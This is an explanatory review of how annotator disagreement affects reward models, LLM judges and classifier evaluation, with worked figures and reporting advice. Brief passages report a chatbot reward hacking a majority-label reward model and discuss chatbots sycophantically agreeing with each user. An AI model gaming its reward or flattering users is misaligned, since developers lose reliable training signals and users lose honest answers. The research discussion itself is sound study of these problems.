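Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotation error, and Xu and colleagues repeat the claim in their argument for keeping variation as an end in itself. The list doesn't quite support this claim, because the errors in the last row are the chatbots' mistakes, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. Those pairs often involve a fact that a developer should check before treating the split as a matter of taste.

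The table has no row for annotators who misclicked, misread the question or had no view. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher who reads a pair afterwards can usually find a stylistic reason for a disagreement, even when a mistake caused it.

### How reward models treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and on all the individual votes. They then recorded the probability that each model gave to whichever answer it favoured, averaged over pairs it had not seen in training:

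| Pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models trained on majority labels were about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on all the votes lowered confidence on both kinds of pairs, but hardly helped to tell them apart.

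The model trained on all MultiPref votes may not be overconfident about diverging pairs. If four annotators split three to one, the right probability is 0.75, and if they split two to two it is 0.50, so an average of 0.66 is reasonable for a mixture of the two. It is stranger that the model averages only 0.67 on pairs where nobody opposed the majority. It seems to have learned how people vote in general but not when they agree.

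### Predicting a spread of rewards

A *distributional reward model* predicts a range of rewards for each answer. Zhang and colleagues' Mean-Var version predicts an average and a variance, and the difference between two answers' rewards follows a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one.

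When two answers have the same average reward, this model can distinguish pairs that most annotators consider tied from pairs they disagree about. If the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two answers.

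The researchers measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen pair with strongly diverging preferences as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. The Bradley-Terry models did so 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Mean-Var reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. A model that predicted the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2, but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences. Both models identified divisive pairs better than the Bradley-Terry models, but a developer who used either one for this purpose would still make many mistakes.

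Estimating the variance also requires more than simple comparisons. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They fix the scale by also recording whether each answer meets a low and a high quality threshold. Mean-Var's fixed cutoffs for ties and strong preferences also provide a scale.

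Their reward model, trained on MultiPref with bars set by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares scored 71.7%. On a benchmark of human preferences, their model scored 58.2% and the Bradley-Terry model 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench may therefore come from information about good answers that DeepSeek supplied rather than from modelling variance.

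People's opinions of an answer may form two peaks, which a bell curve can't represent. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) generates many sample rewards for an answer, and these can form any shape. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, 24% of answers had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The model's samples fell into separate clusters for 63% of these answers, but also for 38% of the answers on which human ratings differed by at most one point, so separate clusters are only weak evidence that people are divided.

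### Dropping the pair

The simplest way to handle a pair that annotators disagree on is to leave it out. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output, and the original release of HelpSteer2 also left out samples with high disagreement. Dropping these pairs takes little effort, and it removes some mistakes along with the differences of opinion.

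Other projects try to remove only the mistakes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that filters out verifiable noise but keeps differences in how highly annotators rate an answer, provided they agree on which answer is better. This leaves open what to do when people prefer opposite answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses reward models to determine which labels to keep and which to reverse, and people agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. But on a matter of taste, a second person's agreement with a reversal doesn't show that the first annotator was wrong.

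Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how dropping disagreement from the training data affects the resulting model. They tuned language models on toxicity ratings that 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave to answers to gender-related prompts. Training on every rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes and 0.039 for training only on answers with complete consensus.

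Much of that difference may come from the amount of data. Even a 4 against a 5 counted as disagreement, so raters disagreed on 85% of the answers and the consensus set was tiny. There were also about three times as many individual ratings as majority votes. A fairer test would drop the same number of ratings at random.

Dropping divided pairs also doesn't make the reward model neutral about them, because it will still score both answers to similar questions using what it learned from other pairs. If annotators usually agreed that longer answers were better, it may give the long answer about necklaces a much higher reward, even though people are divided over whether that answer is better.

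### Training towards a tie

A developer can instead train the reward model to give both answers the same reward. This prevents the majority's taste from determining how the chatbot answers, but it treats a seven-to-three vote as a tie, and the chatbot will tend to keep giving whichever kind of answer it gave before.

The actual share of votes represents annotators' preferences more accurately than a majority label does. Fang and colleagues found that training reward models on vote shares produced smaller reward gaps than training on majority labels, with mixed effects on the models' accuracy. Of the models trained on MultiPref, those using vote shares scored lower than those using majority labels on RewardBench (71.7% versus 75.9%) but higher on the benchmark of human preferences (59.3% versus 57.1%).

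Vote shares seemed more useful in the next step, when the researchers tuned a small chatbot with each reward model. The reward model based on majority labels soon led to worse answers. The researchers attribute this to *reward hacking*, in which the chatbot learns to earn high rewards without giving better answers. Another reward model, rather than people, scored the answers.

Whether a tie is fair also depends on how each side feels about the other's answer. People who prefer the short answer may also be happy with the long one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is common, and that forcing annotators to choose ranks some answers above others even though most people would accept them all.

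In one study, 20 people in Malaysia judged answers to 107 questions on topics such as religion, work and language. Three people saw the three answers to each question and could mark any number of them as acceptable. On 85 questions (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

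The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues never asked which answer people liked best, so their study can't show how often people with different favourites would accept the same answers.

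It is still a good idea to ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable. Treating the pair as a tie does little harm if most people on both sides accept both answers, but it hides a real conflict if each side finds the other's answer unacceptable.

### Asking the user

About a fifth of the diverging pairs in both datasets involved an unclear request. Annotators had to guess what the user meant, but a chatbot can ask the user. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to act as a database server can say in a few words whether they want a description or a command prompt.

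However, questions take up the user's time, and a chatbot that always asked how long its answer should be would soon become tiresome. For a simple request, it may be better to answer the most likely interpretation and offer to answer the other, or to answer both. Clarifying questions also can't settle whether the chatbot should comply with a request that some people consider dangerous, since the user has usually made their wishes clear.

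Developers who want a chatbot to ask clarifying questions may have to correct for how its responses are scored. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' outputs, score responses to unclear requests. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A chatbot trained on scores like these will learn not to ask for clarification.

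### Adapting to the user

Length, format and technical level are well suited to personalization. The company can let users choose short answers, or remember which users keep asking for them, without making anyone else worse off.

A model trained on such preferences should adapt to individuals, not demographic groups, because members of the same group often disagree. In Ali and colleagues' data, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within groups such as women, conservatives or Black participants.

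Halpern and colleagues propose training a small set of reward models and weighting them so that if 70% of annotators prefer an answer, models with 70% of the weight should prefer it too. The method doesn't require annotators' identities or sorting them into groups. The developer then tunes a separate chatbot on each reward model, and could show users answers from all the chatbots, let users pick one, or choose one at random in proportion to the weights. These options closely follow the three forms of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024): presenting a range of reasonable answers, steering to a chosen perspective, and matching the distribution of views in a population.

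The reward models need not correspond to real people. Suppose half of all annotators prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones. These could be the same people or entirely different people, and anonymous percentages for each preference fit both cases. Halpern and colleagues accept that they can't recover the true mixture and aim only to match the percentages. They prove that a small set of reward models can do this approximately, and report that their sets matched the votes better than the best possible single reward model. A single model is easy to beat in this comparison because they count it as giving 100% of its vote to one answer. A Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70% split, though it can't supply several different chatbots.

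Personalization carries more risk when the question concerns politics or facts. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can create echo chambers, and keep their set of reward models small partly for that reason. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent many views across all its users and still simply agree with each user in conversation. The paper recommends that chatbots state the limits of their perspective, point out conflicts of values, and change position for good reasons rather than under pressure. Personalization also assumes that people have stable preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many annotators do.

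### Settling it by policy

For some pairs of responses that divide annotators, the company has to set its chatbot's behavior regardless of what users prefer. For example, if annotators split over whether the chatbot should explain how to physically punish a pet, neither their votes nor the user's wishes settle the question. The company can write a rule and have annotators choose again under it, keeping the new labels separate from the first votes.

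Like a moderation rule, a chatbot policy treats users consistently but overrules some of their views. Ali and colleagues criticize methods that fix principles in advance because such methods can impose a narrow set of values. The company can reduce this problem by making rules only for questions that need them, and not for matters such as how many words to spend on necklaces.

Once the company has a policy, the reward model and any LLM judge have to apply it too. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of answers in MultiPref on which annotators disagreed because one answer complied and the other refused. The LLM judge preferred the complying answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. If a company's policy were to refuse such requests, this judge would often give its chatbot lower scores for following the policy.

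## Evaluating models against labels that disagree

After training its classifier, the forum company has to test it on posts that weren't in the training data. People disagree about some of those posts too, so the company has to decide whose labels to count as correct. That decision alone can change the score by 10 points or more.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

People often claim that a model's accuracy can't exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. By this reasoning, if two annotators agree on 58% of posts, no model can score above 58%.

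Suppose the population splits 70% to 30% on every test post, with the majority choosing "hateful" on some posts and "not hateful" on others. Two annotators picked at random will agree 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority's answer will match a random annotator 70% of the time. The model scores higher because it never gives the minority's answer, which each annotator gives on about 30% of posts.

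If p_c is the share of people who give an item the label c, two random annotators agree with probability Σp_c², while the best possible model matches a random annotator with probability max p_c. The shares add up to 1, so Σp_c² can't be larger than max p_c. The best model should therefore score at least as high as human agreement. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites simulations from 2022 that also showed agreement is not an upper bound on model scores.

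The real limit, when the reference is one random annotator, is the average share of the commonest label. With other references the limit changes, as these figures for the seven-to-three posts show:

| Reference | Model that always gives the majority's answer | Another annotator |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 70% | 58% |
| Majority of 3 annotators | 78% | 61% |
| Majority of 5 annotators | 84% | 63% |
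| Majority of 101 annotators | Almost 100% | 70% |

Two developers could therefore report 78% and 84% for the same model on the same posts, because one paid for three labels per post and the other for five.

The 70% limit also assumes that the model is given only the post. A model that is also told it is predicting Tom's label, and has learned how Tom labels, could match him far more often. Inoshita similarly argues that a ceiling is specific to a group of annotators and to their instructions, context and label options.

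When a question has a right answer, a perfect model can still lose points because of the annotators' mistakes. Suppose 10 out of 100 reference labels are wrong. A model that gets all 100 items right will score 90%. So will a model that repeats the 10 mistakes and makes 10 others, although it is right on only 80 items. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to show that nobody can calculate a model's true accuracy from such a score without knowing how often its mistakes coincide with the annotators'. The authors warn that it usually isn't safe to assume the mistakes are unrelated.

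### Estimating the limit from a few labels

Developers rarely know how the whole population would label an item. If they have three labels for each of the posts that divide people seven to three, the labels will be unanimous 37% of the time and split two to one otherwise. The most common label's share of the three will average 79%, so the developers will set the limit 9 points too high. Annotators' mistakes push the limit down instead, because they look like real disagreement.

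Inoshita tried several corrections on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with an average of 3.4 annotators each. When the labels were grouped into seven classes, the estimated unavoidable error was 26% with one correction and 39% with another. A widely used classifier had an error rate of 39%, so it could improve by about 13 percentage points under the first estimate but not at all under the second.

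Depending on the method, the estimated share of the classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. A true share cannot exceed 100%, so Inoshita treats the top of that range as a warning that the estimate is faulty. The only claim that held up under every check was that at least a third of the errors were unavoidable. A claim that a model has "reached the human ceiling" on a dataset with three labels per item therefore probably depends on the choice of method.

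### Majority, individual votes or the whole split

With several labels per post, the company can compare the classifier's output with the majority label, each annotator's label, or the share of annotators who chose each label.

Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against one annotator at a time and averaging the scores, mainly because some mistakes are worse than others. If nine out of ten annotators call a post hateful, a model that flags it matches 90% of them and a model that doesn't matches 10%, so a model that misses the post loses 0.8 of a point. If six out of ten call it hateful, a model that misses it loses 0.2. A model scored against the majority label loses a full point for either miss.

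The two methods can therefore rank models differently. Suppose one classifier misses a single nine-to-one post and another misses three six-to-four posts. Against the majority labels, the first scores two points higher. When the scores are averaged over annotators, the first loses 0.8 points and the second loses 0.6. The company would probably prefer the second, because many people would have left up the posts it missed.

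A majority label is easier to justify when every item has a right answer and a mistake does equal harm whether the item was obvious or borderline. A missed tumour, for example, is equally bad for the patient either way. Even then, Resnick and colleagues advise testing against the real answer, such as a biopsy result, rather than a vote. They prove that without such an answer, no panel of any fixed size guarantees the true score. Scoring against three annotators' labels can even rank two models in the wrong order when scoring against one annotator's labels would rank them correctly.

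They consider that situation uncommon. It may be more common in medicine, where doctors seldom biopsy a spot that doesn't worry them. A company with a content policy can avoid the problem in a way a hospital can't, by having its head of moderation rule on the test posts and scoring the classifier against those rulings.

Both of these methods ignore a classifier's confidence, so neither scores it higher for predicting that people will disagree. If the company wants to predict its users' reactions, it should compare the classifier's probabilities with the users' votes, using a measure such as cross-entropy or the gap between the predicted and actual vote shares.

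### How many people is a model worth?

A score of 62% tells a manager little without knowing how people would do on the same test. Resnick and colleagues propose converting scores into numbers of people:

1. Set aside one annotator's label on each item as the reference.
2. Draw a panel from the other annotators, combine its labels into one answer per item, and score those answers against the reference.
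3. Repeat this with many different draws, and with larger and larger panels.
4. Find the smallest panel that scores higher than the model.

They call the size of that panel the model's *rater equivalence*. In their illustration, a classifier has a rater equivalence of 1.96, which means that it beats one person and falls just short of two. (The fraction comes from reading between the points on a curve.)

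On the seven-to-three posts, one annotator would match another 58% of the time. The majority vote of a panel of three would match another annotator 61% of the time, and that of a panel of five 63%. A classifier that scores 62% therefore does better than a panel of three but worse than a panel of five. No panel of any size could beat a model that always gives the majority's answer.

This is easier to act on than a percentage, especially if people currently do the work. But the company can inflate the result by combining the panel's labels badly, since a weaker panel makes the model look stronger. Resnick and colleagues provide a method for predicting the next annotator's label from the panel's labels, and prove that it is the best possible if the scores are cross-entropies.

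The result also depends on who is on the panel, since a model that matches five crowdworkers may do worse than one specialist. And because annotators supply the reference, a model that shares their prejudices will score higher for it. Resnick and colleagues add that a model can beat a panel overall and still do worse on part of the material, such as homework by female students.

### Checking an LLM judge

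Developers often replace human annotators with an LLM judge when they evaluate chatbots. They usually check the judge by collecting several human ratings per answer, merging them into a gold label, and counting how often the judge's rating matches it. To choose between judges, they pick the one with the most matches.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, found that this procedure can select the wrong judge. The problem arises when an annotator thinks more than one rating is reasonable, which the researchers call *rating indeterminacy*. Most rating forms allow only one choice, so they don't record the other ratings the annotator considers reasonable.

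Suppose people and two judges rate whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. The judges' percentages come from many runs. People who consider both ratings reasonable choose "not toxic" when they have to pick, while Judge A chooses "toxic".

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Chooses "toxic" if forced | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
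| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A agrees exactly with people about which ratings are reasonable, but it looks far too strict on the forced choice. Judge B matches the forced votes perfectly, so the usual check would select it, even though it never marks both ratings as reasonable. If the company wants to hold back any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, only Judge A will make the right decision.

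An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out the problem as an equation:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of people who hold each set of reasonable ratings, E is the chance that a slip turns one set into another, F is the chance that a person with a given set picks each rating from it, and O is the recorded votes. Many combinations of θ, E and F produce the same O, so collecting more forced choices doesn't help distinguish them.

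The published study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, the judge selected by the standard procedure performed 31% worse than the one selected using sets of reasonable ratings. Performance means how well a judge does a job developers would use it for, such as filtering a chatbot's outputs or estimating how many have some property. In one example from the earlier version, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a common measure of agreement for rating whether summaries were fluent. But its error in estimating the share of fluent summaries was 28 points larger than that of the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

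The existing datasets recorded only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other ratings people would have accepted. They tried a range of values taken from the language models' behaviour, which varied a lot. The loss grew as the simulated people accepted more ratings they hadn't chosen. Because these responses were simulated, the experiments show how much harm indeterminacy could do, but not how much it does with real annotators.

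The remedies take little effort. A developer can add a clearly defined "maybe" or "both are reasonable" option, or let annotators tick every rating they would accept. If the forced choices have already been collected, asking annotators for both kinds of answer on a small sample may be enough. In the simulations, 100 such ratings allowed developers to choose a judge nearly as well as they could with complete data. If only forced choices are available, comparing the full spread of votes usually works better than comparing majority labels.

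The company should also run the judge several times on the same answers. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that LLM judges' scores varied so much between runs that, in the worst case, they were almost arbitrary. The company should score a human annotator against the same reference as well, because a judge that agrees with the gold label 75% of the time is doing well if a person manages 70% but poorly if a person manages 90%.

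### Do language models reproduce the spread of human labels?

A developer might hope to replace a panel of annotators by asking a language model the same question many times. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 comments from GoEmotions. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories. Four language models with no training on the task labelled each comment 40 times at various settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are. The study also tested RoBERTa, a much smaller model that other developers had trained on GoEmotions.

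They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the gap between the people's labels and each model's. It is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. They also checked whether the models' answers varied more on comments that people disagreed on more.

| Model | Divergence from people's labels | Correlation between people's spread and the model's |
|---|---|---|
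| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

None of the four untrained models came close to reproducing the spread. They did best on emotions that people express in obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval and realization. Three of them used "disapproval" and "annoyance" too often and "neutral" too rarely.

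Less of the problem concerns disagreement than the divergence suggests. On comments where every annotator had chosen the same emotion, the untrained models still had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Often these models had chosen a different label from the annotators. Some of the remaining divergence comes from having few annotators, since three to five votes give only a rough picture of how a population would divide among 28 categories. The researchers also deliberately included many comments on which no two annotators agreed. The correlations, which are weak, are better evidence about the spread of labels.

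RoBERTa's advantage would be partly due to memorization if some of the 2,000 comments were also in its training data. The researchers conclude that closing the gap requires training on the same kind of data rather than using a larger model. But all four language models were among their developers' smaller ones, so the study provides little evidence about what the largest models can do.

Adjusting the models' answers afterwards helped a little. The best method, which learned how a model's frequencies corresponded to people's for each emotion, reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it slightly for Qwen3-8B. All of these methods need human labels, so a company that wants to know how its users disagree still has to ask many of them. It may then be able to train a model to estimate how users would label other posts.

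### What 92 comparisons can show

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests whether models can judge research. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to pick the proposal that experts preferred. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would match them 77% of the time.

Sixty percent of 92 pairs is about 55, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Random guessing would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, but the result is weaker evidence of skill than it seems because this model was the best of those tested. If ten models had all been guessing independently, the best would do this well about a third of the time.

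The evidence for a gap between models and people is much stronger. If a model's true rate of agreement with the experts were 77%, it would score 60% or lower in fewer than one in a thousand tests of this size. This calculation treats an estimate, the 77%, as exact, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error in that estimate would not change the conclusion.

A model could exceed the human figure here too. If that figure means that one expert matches another 77% of the time, and experts split in the same proportion on every pair, a model that always sided with the majority could score 87%. A future model that scored 80% would then be better than one expert at predicting another's choice, and might still have room to improve.

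TASTE can't show whether the experts preferred the better proposals. Finding out would require carrying out the research, or at least waiting to see which ideas worked. It also can't rank models with similar scores. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 370 pairs.

### More items or more annotators?

With money for 1,000 labels, the company could get one label on each of 1,000 posts or ten on each of 100. Researchers have given apparently opposite advice about which is better.

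*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) favours rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. The researchers had professional translators mark the errors in translations of 181 documents, with 15 versions in German and 13 in Chinese. Three translators checked each version. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a second study kept the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first. For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

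A simple formula explains why. Suppose the company wants the average difference in score between two models. If N is the number of items and K is the number of annotators per item, the variance of its estimate is

(a + b/K) / N

where a is how much the true difference varies from item to item, and b is how much annotators vary on the same item. With a fixed budget of B = N × K labels, this equals (aK + b)/B, which is always smallest when K is 1. If a is 0.04, b is 0.16 and the budget is 1,000 labels, the standard error is 1.4 points with one annotator per item and 2.4 points with ten.

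Work on significance testing seems to contradict this. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated a model that answers exactly as people do and another that is slightly worse, to find how many labels it takes to tell them apart. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 annotators per item for a measure based on the distance between the model's average rating and people's.

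Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the exercise by resampling real labels, and made the worse model by randomly changing 30% of the answers. These are the smallest budgets, of those they tried, that gave a significant result:

| Data | Measure | Labels | Annotators per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
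| Chatbot safety (DICES) | Accuracy against the majority | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | Distance between vote shares | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toxic comments | Accuracy against the majority | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments | Distance between vote shares | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

Much of the conflict disappears once the measure is taken into account. The formula above applies when the company averages scores against individual annotators. Distance between vote shares works differently, because a few votes give a poor estimate of each share, and adding more items doesn't correct it. Suppose one classifier predicts that 70% of people will call each of the seven-to-three posts hateful, which is exactly right, and another predicts 90%:

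| Annotators per post | Average distance for the 70% prediction | Average distance for the 90% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 points | 34 points |
| 3 | 21 points | 27 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 20 points |

With one annotator per post, the wrong prediction scores better, and would still do so with a million posts. With three annotators per post, the right prediction scores better, but only by 6 points when the gap should be 20. The distances are accurate only with tens of annotators per post.

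Some measures of probability avoid this problem. The cross-entropy of a single vote averages 0.61 for the 70% prediction and 0.76 for the 90% prediction, so the company can rank the two correctly with one vote on each of many posts. Homan and colleagues also found that labelling more items is better than collecting more votes per item when the measure counts the items on which one model comes closer to people than the other. Small errors in the vote shares often don't change which model is closer on an item.

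The simulations may also overstate the value of more annotators for the company, for two reasons. First, both simulations spread the worse model's faults evenly across items, so a few items are enough to reveal them. A real classifier might fail only on sarcasm, or only on posts about one religion, and ten conversations could easily miss that. Second, the simulated models gave as many answers per item as there were annotators, so some of the benefit of a larger K came from measuring the models more precisely. A developer can get that precision by running a model more times, without paying more annotators.

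What the company wants to learn should decide how it spends the money:

| Aim | Measure | Where to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models by average quality | Average score against individual annotators | More items, with one annotator each |
| Compare predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy on individual votes | More items |
| See how closely a model reproduces the split on each item | Distance between vote shares | Tens of annotators per item |
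| Check a model against majority opinion | Accuracy against the majority | Enough annotators to settle the majority, especially on divided items |

The number of people matters as well as the number of labels, because one unusually strict person can affect many items. In the toxic comments dataset, the same few people labelled batches of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues took this into account, the number of labels needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Riley and colleagues limited the effect of strictness on system rankings by having the same person rate every system's output for a given item. For German, this made the rankings roughly twice as stable as when outputs were assigned freely.

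### What to report

Someone who reads an evaluation needs enough detail to tell what the score means. The company should report:

- **The reference.** State whether the score is against individual annotators, a majority, the whole split, a ruling by the policy's owner or outside evidence, and how many annotators labelled each item.
- **A human score on the same test.** Leave each annotator out of the reference when scoring that annotator, or the comparison will flatter people.
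- **Any claimed ceiling.** Give the method and a range, and don't use the agreement rate as a substitute.
- **Results by level of agreement.** Keep unanimous and divided items apart, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend.
- **The uncertainty.** Calculate intervals by resampling annotators as well as items, and say how many models competed if the report singles out the best.
- **The form.** Say whether annotators could choose "unsure" or accept more than one label.
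- **The judge.** For an LLM judge, give the model version, the prompt, the number of runs and how often its ratings changed between them.
- **The individual labels.** Publish them with anonymous annotator codes where privacy allows, so that others can recalculate the score against a different reference.
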